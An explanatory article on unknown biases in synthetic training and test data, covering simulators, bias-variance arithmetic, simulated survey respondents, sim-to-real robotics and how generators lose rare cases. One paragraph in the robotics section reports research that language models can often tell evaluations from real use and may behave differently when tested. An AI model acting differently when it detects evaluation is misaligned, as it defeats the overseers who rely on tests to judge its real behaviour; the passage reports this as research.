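# Unknown biases in synthetic datasets: why developers miss them and how audits can find them

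## What is an unknown bias in a synthetic dataset?

Synthetic data are records, text, images or interactions produced by a model or simulator, called the generator, rather than collected from the world. Developers use them to train and test AI systems, mostly because real data are scarce, private, or expensive or dangerous to collect. A system's target population is the people, cases or situations it will be used on once deployed. Synthetic data are useful only to the extent that they resemble this population in the ways that matter for the task.

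A dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and what its use requires. Collecting more of the same data does not remove it. An unknown bias is one that the developers have not named and therefore do not test for.

Suppose a company trains a car's cyclist detector on simulated street scenes. The simulator renders streets at every hour, and many scenes include cyclists, but the script that adds the cyclists follows a daytime timetable that a programmer once entered to get the traffic moving. As a result, every cyclist in the dataset rides in daylight. The detector passes a test on scenes the company set aside, and it passes every other simulated test too, because the same program generates them all. When a car using the detector later encounters a real cyclist at dusk, the detector misses her.

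### Where synthetic data come from

One source of synthetic data is a generative model fitted to real records. Given a dataset of hospital patients, for example, the model estimates how the variables are related and generates artificial patients. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists techniques for generating tabular data like this. Some are statistical, such as copulas (functions that join the distributions of separate variables into one), and others are neural networks, such as generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. The World Economic Forum's *Synthetic Data* (2025) gives typical uses, such as statistical offices releasing detailed data without exposing the people behind them and medical researchers filling out groups that clinical trials under-represent.

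A hand-built simulator instead produces scenes from rules that people write, such as how light falls, how cars brake and when pedestrians cross the road. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) defines simulators as programs that encode a system's probabilistic behaviour and enact it. They are popular where a real trial might hurt someone. According to the World Economic Forum, the robotaxi company Waymo built a virtual copy of San Francisco's streets to test its vehicles in conditions that are rare or unsafe to stage.

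Developers prompt one language model to write instructions, dialogues, reasoning or entire corpora. They then use this text to evaluate other models or to fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller dataset), as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Some social scientists have a language model answer surveys in place of human respondents. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls this in-silico sampling and distinguishes it from writing training text.

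Any of these could produce the cyclist gap. A generative model fitted to dashcam footage would reproduce it if the camera cars stopped recording at 5 p.m. A language model asked for ten thousand descriptions of a street with a cyclist might well set all of them on pleasant mornings.

Developers now routinely train the largest AI systems on synthetic data. In *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI states that it trained the model on synthetic text, images, video and audio, some of it generated by its earlier models GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The summary does not give the proportion of training data that was synthetic. Some makers of open models publish amounts. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of synthetic text and code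 for the Trinity family of language models, mostly by rephrasing web pages. The largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens of synthetic and collected data combined. *It's All Training* (2026) describes language models trained entirely on synthetic text, almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) found model-generated data at nearly all stages of AI development, not only training.

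Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) argue in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that the risks of synthetic data depend on its makers' assumptions about the world at least as much as on any link to collected records. A simulation of the board game Go is reliable without any collected data because the rules describe the game completely. They contrast this with Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm, which learned from mostly male résumés to mark women down. Amazon could in principle have simulated the résumés of successful women, but it would have had to guess what those look like. The street simulator relies on both known rules and guesses. The physics of fading light is well understood, so the program may render dusk convincingly, but nobody has equations for when people cycle home.

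### What makes a difference a bias

P is the distribution of cases in the target population, and Q is the distribution the generator draws from. In the simplest case, a dataset is biased when Q differs from P in something the dataset's use depends on.

Suppose that in the city where the car will drive, 10% of street scenes contain a cyclist, 20% take place at dusk, and cyclists are equally common at dusk and by day. Then 2% of real scenes show a cyclist at dusk. The simulator can match the 10% and the 20% and still produce no such scenes if it puts all its cyclists in daylight, where 12.5% of scenes will then contain one. Checking the overall shares of cyclist scenes and dusk scenes would not reveal the omission.

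Something like this happens with real records. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, fitted simple generators to records of real fatal crashes in the United States and tested the synthetic crashes against authentic ones. A generator built from decision trees failed every test of how the variables depend on one another. A copula passed the checks on single variables and came out as borderline on the dependence test, with a p-value of 0.105. (That would not count as a failure at the usual 5% threshold, so the decision trees are the better evidence.)

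Bias differs from chance error because generating more data doesn't remove it. Even a perfect generator will sometimes miss the dusk cyclists in a small batch. If they belong in 2% of scenes, a hundred scenes have about a 13% chance of containing none, and a thousand scenes have a chance of less than two in a billion. The company's simulator would still produce no cyclists at dusk in ten million scenes. Fitted models can also have persistent errors. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that when the form of a model cannot match the target distribution, its samples can systematically misrepresent key features of that distribution.

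The definition includes the words "what its use requires" because a gap that is harmless in one use can be harmful in another. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) similarly describes data as biased with respect to their ability to meet a given set of information goals. For example, *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) painted synthetic road signs into real photographs. Small objects make up 42% of the generated set, against 24–34% in the natural distribution. This was deliberate, because a detector trained on real data alone had almost no success with small signs of the rare classes. The surplus helps in training, but it would bias a test of how well a detector will do on ordinary roads.

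The missing cyclists in the simulated city also cause a second problem. Dark scenes there never contain a cyclist, so a detector can treat darkness as evidence against a cyclist without losing any accuracy on the dataset. Darkness is then a shortcut, a feature that a model learns to use and that predicts the answer in the dataset but not in the world. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier that has learned to identify dogs by colour and so misclassifies white dogs. Whether a model takes a shortcut also depends on its earlier training. If the company had taken a model already trained on many real night-time photographs and fine-tuned it on the simulated scenes, the model might have kept some of its ability to detect cyclists at dusk, or it might have lost that ability during fine-tuning.

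A subgroup, such as cyclists at dusk, is the part of a dataset that shares one or more attributes. An average can hide poor performance on a subgroup. If a detector finds 98% of cyclists by day and 40% at dusk, and a fifth of real cyclists are out at dusk, it finds 86.4% overall, and that figure doesn't show that the failures are concentrated at dusk. *SynthFaces* (2026), which presents a synthetic face dataset, addresses this with a probe set that has equal numbers for every combination of a fixed list of demographic labels. It found substantial variation between groups in how well models preserved a person's identity. Combinations matter because a detector can do well on cyclists overall and well at dusk overall but still miss cyclists at dusk. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, recall a similar problem in the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's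 analysis of lawsuits by black women in the United States. The women could not establish sex discrimination, since it did not apply to white women, or race discrimination, since it did not apply to black men.

### Accurate data about an unjust world

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias from societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. Societal bias remains when the data are representative and accurate but record objectionable social structures, so comparing Q with P will not show it. Arrest records can have both. They measure crime inaccurately, and the error is larger for some races than others if the police arrest people unequally. A perfect count of crimes would remove that error but would still reflect how a society chooses to define crime.

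Reducing bias in one sense can increase it in the other. *Picturing Perceptions* (2026) measures bias in people and machines against official figures, which show that about 86.8% of registered nurses in the United States are women. An image generator whose nurses are 87% women represents the profession accurately. One that draws equal numbers of men and women has a statistical bias, though its makers may have wanted it and may be able to defend it. Equal numbers are probably better for a recruitment brochure, but they are a mistake when estimating how many uniforms to order in each size.

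The missing dusk cyclists are a statistical bias. An example of a normative bias is a fast road that cyclists avoid because it has no cycle lane or street lamps. A faithful simulation will show hardly any cyclists there, which suits the detector but not a planner who counts simulated cyclists to decide which roads should get a lane. A check against real traffic would find no error.

### Measured, unmeasured and unnamed

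Developers have measured some of the biases in their data, such as the surplus of small signs in the road-sign images. They know about others but have not measured them. The same paper notes that a synthetic sign can appear only where a real sign once stood, so a merge sign, which belongs at a ramp entrance, may appear where no merge sign would be. The paper does not measure that bias. If the cyclist company had measured its own bias, it would have a report listing dusk cyclists at 0% in its dataset and 2% on real streets. If it knew about the bias but had not measured it, its manual would include a warning that nobody has checked what times of day the cyclists appear. The company has neither the report nor the warning. Nobody has identified the bias, so nobody has thought to write a test for it.

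A bias can be hard to measure even after it has been identified. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) describes a method that, on CelebA, a collection of real photographs of celebrities, found a bias towards the visible area of a person's hair. Few people would have thought to check for this bias, and it could not be quantified directly because CelebA has no label for how much hair is showing. Tests tend to follow existing labels. According to *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models* (2024), test sets for language models concentrate on a few familiar biases, such as gender, race and religion, and may reflect their creators' own blind spots.

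An audit is a structured search, by the developer or an outsider, for faults in a dataset or in a model trained on it. Rafe and Das trace the method from early studies that tested online platforms for discrimination by feeding them controlled inputs from outside, to later schemes for companies to examine and document their own systems. An audit of synthetic data usually needs a real reference set, which is a sample from the target population to compare with the synthetic data. The simulated city, for example, is internally consistent, and its data contain no sign that people also cycle after sunset.

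The choice of real data for the reference set affects which biases a comparison can find. The UK Statistics Authority advises producers to compare synthetic data with the original real data. This will catch what the generator lost or distorted, especially unusual cases, but not what was missing from the original. The Authority also warns that real data may contain hidden biases, which the synthetic version then reproduces. For example, if camera cars stopped recording before dusk, their footage would show no cyclists at dusk, and neither would synthetic data from a generator fitted to that footage.

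Some generators make new examples of a rare class by placing each one between two real examples. If those two are also in the reference set, the new example scores well just because it lies near them. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) argues that no amount of extra data fixes this. It proposes starting from a dataset with many real members of the class, removing most of them, running the generator on what is left, and scoring the output against the removed examples.

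### Unknown to whom?

Whether a bias is unknown depends on whose knowledge we mean. Cyclists and drivers know that cyclists ride home in the dark in December. The programmer who typed in the timetable knew what it said, but may not have known that another team would one day train a detector on the scenes. That team knows what the detector is for but has never read the timetable. The bias is therefore unknown to the people who could test for it, even though each fact the company needs is known to someone.

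Researchers differ on who must be unaware of a bias for it to count as "unknown", which makes the literature confusing. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) offers a way to reduce "unknown dataset biases" in systems that interpret text without first identifying those biases. The paper tests its method on challenge sets, which researchers build around faults they have already noticed, so the people running the method knew about the biases even though the method was given no information about them. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) calls a weakness a "known unknown" where the model reliably signals low confidence, because developers get a warning, and an "unknown unknown" where nobody has established how the model performs in some situation. The cyclist detector falls into the second category, especially if it reports an empty road at dusk with high confidence.

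Collecting real data brings developers into occasional contact with the people the data describe. Synthetic data can cut that contact, a worry that Kapania and colleagues take up from earlier critics, and developers then lose one of the easier ways to learn about a bias. An afternoon with a local cycling club would probably have exposed the daytime timetable. But such contact would not have helped with a bias like the one in the celebrity photographs, because the people in the pictures had no more reason than the researchers to suspect that the area of visible hair mattered.

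## Why do unknown biases limit what simulations can be used for?

Generating more records with a simulator reduces the random error in an estimate but leaves any bias unchanged. A large simulated dataset can therefore still give inaccurate results, and if the bias is unknown, no one can judge how far to trust those results.

### A million simulated records can be worth 131 real ones

Statisticians split the expected error of an estimate into two parts:

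mean squared error = bias² + variance

Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over many repetitions. Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the truth, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. For a share s estimated from n independent records, the variance is s(1 − s)/n, so adding records reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias.

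Suppose 30% of a city's residents would use a new night bus, and a simulator of residents estimates 34%. The typical errors below are root mean squared errors, in percentage points.

| Records | Typical error, simulated residents | Typical error, real residents drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.0 | 0.05 |

A million simulated residents give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.339 to 0.341, which is very narrow but excludes the true share, 0.30. A sample of about 131 real residents would do as well. At that size, the sample's variance, 0.30 × 0.70/131, roughly equals the simulator's squared bias, 0.04² = 0.0016.

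Merging the two kinds of data carelessly is worse than using the real data alone. If the bus company already has 1,000 real answers and adds the million simulated ones with equal weight, the simulated records far outnumber the real ones, and the merged dataset is again worth only about 131 real answers.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, apply the same calculation to language models that predict survey results. They compared sixteen models' predictions with real people's published answers to 961 questions, and divided the variance of one real answer by each model's mean squared error. By this measure, the models were worth between 6 and 23 randomly chosen respondents. On 250 poll questions asked after the models' training had ended, the range was 7 to 49. A user who knows that a simulator is worth r respondents can safely combine it with n real answers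 by counting its prediction as r extra respondents, which makes the combined estimate worth n + r. The weight needn't be exact, because any weight up to 2r gives a better estimate than ignoring the simulator, but it needs to be in the tens for these models.

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the results, ran four experiments with simulated respondents. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) reports that more data and bigger models did not help.

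All these results depend on having real answers to compare with. The bus company has only its simulator, so it cannot calculate that its million simulated records are as informative as 131 real ones. If the bias were 0.4 points, they would be as informative as about 13,000 real records, and if it were 12 points, about 15. The confidence interval would be about equally narrow in each case.

### Reweighting needs a name for the bias

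Developers who know how the simulator's mix of cases differs from the real mix can often correct the difference by reweighting the simulated data. They give each record of type x a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the share of type x cases in the target population and q(x) is their share in the simulated data.

Say half of the city's residents are under 50, and 40% of them would take the night bus, compared with 20% of the older half. The overall rate is then 30%. The simulator gets both groups' rates right but draws 70% of its residents from the under-50s, so it estimates 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.34. Weighting each younger resident by 0.5/0.7 and each older one by 0.5/0.3 brings the estimate back to 0.30. The weights increase the variance about as much as discarding 16% of the records would, which hardly matters with a million records.

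Now suppose the simulator gets the ages right but draws too many renters instead. Half of the real residents rent, and 40% of renters but only 20% of owners want the bus, whatever their age. With 70% renters, the estimate is 0.34 again. Every age weight equals 1, so weighting by age does nothing. Weighting by housing would work if someone thought of it and the records included housing. If nobody thinks of it, the company may weight by age, sex and district, find that the result barely changes, and be reassured.

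Identifying the bias isn't always enough to correct it, either. The simulator in the cyclist example produces no cyclists at dusk, so q(x) is zero there and reweighting can't add them. Reweighting also changes only how much each simulated person counts, so if every kind of simulated resident says yes too often, the error remains.

People who release synthetic data often have to deal with this problem for users they will never meet. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case of a hospital that fits a generator to its real patient records and shares the synthetic patients. The usual check is to run some analyses on both datasets and compare the results. A common choice is to tabulate every pair of variables. With real footage for comparison, that check would catch the missing dusk cyclists, but it would miss the gap in a simulator that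 has cyclists at dusk and cyclists in the rain but none at dusk in the rain.

The hospital can't test every analysis its users will run, because it doesn't know them all. If it did, as Kulynych and colleagues point out, it could run them on the real records and share the results, without needing synthetic patients. For some simple models, mathematicians can use the tested analyses to bound the error of an untested one, but such bounds are hard to extend to complex analyses. Outside those cases, neither the hospital nor the user knows which properties of the real records the synthetic data preserves.

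Privacy sets a further limit, because a synthetic dataset cannot both protect patients and guarantee accurate answers to every question. An attacker who gets accurate enough answers to a number of simple questions proportional to the number of patients can reconstruct most patients' private information. For the 2020 United States census, the Census Bureau chose in advance which statistics its privacy-protected data would preserve, such as population counts for drawing electoral districts, and users can be fairly sure of those results. This approach would work much less well for the European Health Data Space, a scheme for reusing medical records across borders, because many of its intended uses are still undefined when the data are released.

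### A test inside the simulation repeats its mistakes

A test on simulated scenes measures performance on the simulator's distribution, Q, and doesn't measure how Q differs from the real distribution. The cyclist detector from the earlier example finds 86.4% of real cyclists but would score 98% in such a test, because every simulated cyclist rides by day. Running more simulated tests would narrow the confidence interval around 98% without moving it closer to 86.4%.

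The simulated test can also lead the team to choose the worse of two detectors. Suppose one has learned to treat darkness as evidence against a cyclist, while the other checks dark scenes as thoroughly as bright ones. The simulation's dark scenes contain no cyclists, so the second detector gains nothing by checking them. It also sometimes mistakes a litter bin for a cyclist, which lowers its score. A team that picks the higher score will therefore put the detector with the shortcut on the road.

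Testing in a second simulator would help if its faults were independent of those in the first. For language models standing in for survey respondents, they mostly aren't. If the errors of the sixteen models had been unrelated, Bang and colleagues calculate, the models together would have been worth 207 respondents on the older surveys. Combined in the best way, they were worth 25, against 23 for the best model alone. The two strongest models were almost three times closer to each other than to the real answers. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. (Street simulators written by separate teams may share fewer mistakes than language models trained on much the same public text, so these numbers don't carry over directly.)

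Repeating a simulation is no better as a check. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research centre's blog post, describes a study of attitudes to plant-based meat by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr. They ran the same survey in three weekly waves, generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and collected three samples of real people. The synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the real people's. A market researcher who got the same answer from two runs of the simulation would therefore have learned very little about customers.

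### Simulated respondents can match the total and distort the groups

Surveys are useful for finding unknown biases because simulated answers can be compared with real ones. These comparisons also show how a simulation can pass the most obvious test and still mislead its users.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four language models the demographic profiles of real respondents and asked the models to answer as those people. The real answers came from the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. When the researchers asked for a probability for each possible answer, the overall distributions came close to the human ones, especially for the American questions, so the simulation would have passed a check that looked only at those distributions.

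The results for groups within those totals were badly wrong. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers is explained by a person's group, from 0% (knowing the group doesn't help predict the answer) to 100% (the group fully determines the answer). Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% in the simulated answers.

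Two populations can have the same overall share of yes answers even if one is much more divided by political camp, so a check on that share cannot tell them apart. In a simplified case, two camps of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. If 56% of one camp and 44% of the other say yes, the overall share is 50%, and camp explains about 1.4% of the variation in answers. If the shares are 91% and 9%, the overall share is still 50%, but camp explains 67% of the variation.

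The distortion matters to anyone who uses simulated people to decide which group to address. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the models inflated the gaps between groups two to fourfold and identified the wrong group in 50–72% of cases. For the questions on values, up to 41% of cases showed a large split between groups where real people showed almost none. The researchers also weighted the simulated groups to match their real shares of the population, to check whether their sampling explained the good overall match. The match barely changed. This weighting would not have corrected the errors in the groups, because it doesn't change each group's answers.

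The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest. All four models (two Claude and two Llama) are now some way behind the best, though, and the study tested only prompts based on demographic profiles. More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report from September, compared synthetic surveys with real ones and found especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Its chapter on public opinion, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), written for Verasight, found that synthetic samples failed to reproduce people's response patterns on both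 political and non-political questions.

A smaller comparison from October 2026 found a loss of variety. Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* put one open question to 120 synthetic design and technology professionals: what is the name of the field that turns insights about people's needs into better products? The firm had already asked 604 real professionals. Both sets of answers led to the conclusion that "UX" (user experience) is the dominant term, which 84% of the synthetic respondents used and about 70% of the humans. But the synthetic answers contained far fewer distinct terms. For a team that only wanted to know the leading name, the simulation was good enough. A team looking for rival names would have missed some. (The platform sometimes reworded the question and ran it as an interview, so some of the difference may come from the format.)

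In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) studied this loss within social groups. They compared text from four language models with answers from 3,200 real participants across 16 demographic identities. The models' answers varied less than those of real group members, and their portrayals tended to resemble what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say about themselves.

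A simulation can flatten groups and exaggerate the differences between them at the same time, if flattening means less variety within a group. In the example with two camps, moving from 56% and 44% to 91% and 9% makes each camp more uniform and pushes the camps apart. Chen and colleagues, however, present their result as the opposite of flattening. Group differences can also go wrong in ways other than exaggeration. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) reviews earlier research that found that links between people's characteristics and their answers sometimes had the wrong sign.

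Users also can't tell in advance which questions a simulator will get wrong. The best model in the study by Bang and colleagues was, on average, as accurate as a survey of 23 respondents. It did better than that on three-quarters of the questions, but the worst tenth produced half of its squared error. Morris, Leff and Enns found that their simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Users can check a simulation only on questions that real people have already answered, and they don't need a simulation for those.

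A few real survey results can make a model's estimates much more accurate. On a set of weekly American polls, the best model alone gave as much information as 31 respondents. Adding twelve more models raised that number by 1.5, while adding real results from three other questions in the same survey raised it by 7. For estimates about a subgroup, the model alone gave as much information as 27 members of the group, and as much as 163 when its prompt included the real result for the whole population.

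Bang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple correction. Suppose the simulator predicts c for the question of interest and c′ for a related question whose true answer, θ′, the researcher knows. The corrected estimate is θ′ + (c − c′). If the simulator overstates both answers by four points, the subtraction removes the error. This is one of the few corrections that can work on a bias nobody has identified, but it depends on the two errors being alike. For errors of equal size, a correlation of 0.8 multiplies the simulator's worth by 2.5, while a correlation below 0.5 makes the corrected estimate worse than the original.

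### From simulated robots to real ones

Roboticists call the drop in performance from simulation to the real world the sim-to-real gap. *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), which presents a generator of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, reports tests of a control model on real tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. The model succeeded 9% of the time when trained on ten real demonstrations, about 30% when trained only on simulated ones, and 42% when trained on both. The simulated data clearly helped, but the model trained only on simulated data still failed about 70% of the time. Some of those failures probably reflect hard tasks rather than faults in the simulation.

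Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing from Pixels*, studied how a robot's performance changes as the simulated share of its training data grows. They tested more than 40 trained controllers on a real robot that had to push an object across a table using camera images. Simulated demonstrations improved performance a lot when real ones were scarce. The gains levelled off as the researchers added more simulated demonstrations, but adding real ones raised the level at which performance levelled off. This is roughly what we would expect from the bias and variance formula. For this task, errors in the simulated physics seemed to matter more than errors in how the scene looked.

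The main response to the gap between simulation and reality is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulator's settings so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes an object detector trained only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. The developers didn't need to know what the real table looked like, because a detector trained on thousands of unrealistic tables learns to ignore the table.

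Randomisation can therefore protect against values that nobody anticipated, but only in settings that developers chose to vary. *RoboTwin 2.0* varies only clutter, lighting, background, table height and the wording of instructions. It doesn't vary friction, so its randomisation doesn't cover a real object that slides more easily than its simulated copy. The cyclist company might randomise the weather, road surface, jacket colours and position of the sun, but its cyclists would still follow the daytime timetable, because the timetable doesn't look like a setting. Developers could try to vary everything in the program, but that wouldn't cover things the program leaves out, such as the glare of a wet windscreen.

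AI agents tested in a simulated environment may also recognise that it is a simulation. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. But if it does, the results show how it behaves when tested rather than in real use. A developer can remove obvious clues, such as invented company names or suspiciously tidy files, but any clues that nobody has noticed will remain.

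### Real data have biases too

The comparison with 131 real residents assumed that the residents were a random sample and answered honestly. Actual surveys fall short of these assumptions. Keeter's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) reports that polls before the American elections in November generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) examines online surveys that people can choose to join, where some participants give bogus answers. Trap questions and automated screening improved the data somewhat, but matching participants to voter records did not reduce the error.

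If the bus company's real survey had a bias of five points, a simulator with a bias of four would be the better choice at any sample size. In practice, real data have usually been more accurate, though sometimes by less than one might expect. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared both with the results of 14 races. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for averages of real polls. Elections are unusual in providing a true answer. Bang and colleagues had to score their simulators against published surveys, so a model that repeated a survey's bias would have scored better for it.

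Some uses of simulation can tolerate a bias of unknown size. Kulynych and colleagues accept synthetic data for exploratory work, where an analyst looks for ideas to confirm later on real records. Comparisons between two versions of a simulation can also be accurate if a bias affects both equally. If the simulator estimates support for the night bus at 34% with a €3 fare and 26% with a €4 fare, and both figures are four points too high, the estimated drop of eight points is still correct. The estimated drop would be wrong if the simulator exaggerated how much people care about fares. Some evidence supports using simulations for comparisons. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes earlier work in which language models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did.

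A simulator also lets developers change one thing in a scene and keep everything else the same, which they can't do on a real street. A programmer who suspects the timetable is at fault can take a thousand daytime scenes, keep every cyclist in place, lower the sun and run the detector again. The programmer would see the detector's misses within hours, and could then generate as many dusk cyclists as the training set needs.

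## How do biases enter synthetic data without anyone intending them?

The bias in the cyclist data came from a programmer's timetable. Biases can also enter when developers choose source data, fit a generator, write prompts, filter the output, protect privacy, correct an imbalance, or train a new generator on the output of an old one. Developers usually have good reasons for these choices, and the resulting dataset may pass every check they planned.

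### Biased sources produce biased copies

Microsoft's FaceSynthetics contains 100,000 computer-generated faces, all derived from scans of 511 real people. Whitney and Norman (2024) point out in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that only 30 of the scans show Black men. The software varies hair, expression and clothing, but generating more faces doesn't add new people to the scans. If the software used every scan equally often, the dataset would contain almost 5,900 faces of Black men, all built on the same 30 heads.

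Language models can pass on a bias through the text they write. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write biographies of people in six professions, including nurses and architects. They then fine-tuned the same model on different mixtures of these and real biographies, with up to 50% synthetic, and tested how well it identified the professions in real biographies, half of them men's and half women's. Adding synthetic biographies made the model more accurate for men and less accurate for women at every share tested.

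Most of the prompts in this experiment asked for biased text, so the results mainly show how a bias spreads once it is in the data. But one prompt did not indicate gender, and text from this neutral prompt led to the largest disparities when the fine-tuned models recommended job candidates. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of gender balance in the neutral biographies, an accidental bias that a developer might easily miss.

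### Generators lose rare cases

*Sweden · When the infrequent disappears from the model* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) describes a synthetic population from which nine countries of origin were missing. The case comes from experiments that Johnson and Hajisharif first reported in 2024. *The ontological politics of synthetic data* (Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson, 2025) explains that the experiments used generative adversarial networks trained on real records from the 1990 United States census. People in the real data came from 40 countries, but in one of the first synthetic versions they came from only 31. Very few people in the real data came from the missing nine. Rare occupations and levels of education disappeared too. One generator was designed to improve fairness, but it also tended to miss rare cases.

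A generator can also shrink a rare group without removing it. Suppose 90% of the complaints a shop receives concern late deliveries, 9% concern damaged goods and 1% concern allergic reactions. A generator that overproduces common cases might, in effect, raise each share to the power 1.25 and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. The share of allergic reactions becomes

0.01^1.25 / (0.90^1.25 + 0.09^1.25 + 0.01^1.25) ≈ 0.0032 / 0.929 ≈ 0.0034

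| | Late deliveries | Damaged goods | Allergic reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real complaints | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After one round | 94.4% | 5.3% | 0.34% |
| After two rounds | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.09% |

The second round assumes that a new generator learns the first one's output perfectly and sharpens it in the same way. In 10,000 complaints, the number of allergic reactions falls from 100 to 34 after the first round and to 9 after the second.

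Developers can cause this kind of sharpening with an ordinary setting. A language model's temperature, T, controls how it picks each word: the software raises the probability of every candidate to the power 1/T and rescales. A temperature of 0.8 therefore gives the power 1.25. Developers may lower the temperature to get fewer garbled sentences, and reduce the variety of the text at the same time. (The effect on whole topics depends on how the choices of single words combine, so it needn't match the table.)

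Models trained to follow instructions can lose much more. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A every time. When they asked it once to describe the distribution, it gave the correct shares. Across five tasks like this, the average error was 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for describing, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

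Developers can therefore avoid some of the loss by asking a model for the shares and drawing the samples with an ordinary program. The model's descriptions also more than halved the error for simulated survey respondents. But this method only works for attributes someone thinks to ask about. A developer who gets the right mix of complaint types may still have simulated customers who all write in the same polite tone.

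The problem has persisted since GPT-4o's release in 2024. *PRISM* (2026), a paper from October on making language models' output more varied, describes models whose answers cluster around a few familiar types. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this happens because people who rate answers during training prefer familiar text. That probably isn't the whole cause, because Jang and colleagues found the same loss of variety in a Mistral model whose published training didn't include learning from human ratings. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of its training, the sampling error rose from 0.24 before instruction training to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages.

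A generator may misrepresent a group because the group is small or because the relationships between its attributes are complicated. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) call it disparate impact when replacing real data with synthetic data harms some groups more than others. They tested generators on artificial data whose true distribution they knew. When one group made up 10% of the records, the synthetic data represented it less accurately than the larger group. They then made the groups equal in size but gave one of them more complicated relationships between its attributes. Generators too simple to capture those relationships did worse on that group. When a group was both smaller and more complicated, the two disadvantages added up.

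### Prompts and simulators omit what their authors didn't imagine

*Real Risks of Fake Data* describes how one author used Synthesis AI's software to generate faces for testing facial recognition. The software let users specify age, race, gender, pose and lighting, and the author asked for race to be random. The first dataset had equal numbers of men and women, but most of the faces were white. The software lacked options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women, so choosing race at random could not produce them. A user who checked only gender balance would have approved the dataset.

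Asking a language model for a random choice can also introduce bias. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of cases when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% of cases when told not to pick 42. A template that asks for "a patient of random age" could easily produce far too many 42-year-olds. The developer might spot that pattern, but a template may also leave the patient's job, accent and family to the model, and few people would count how often each of those details recurs.

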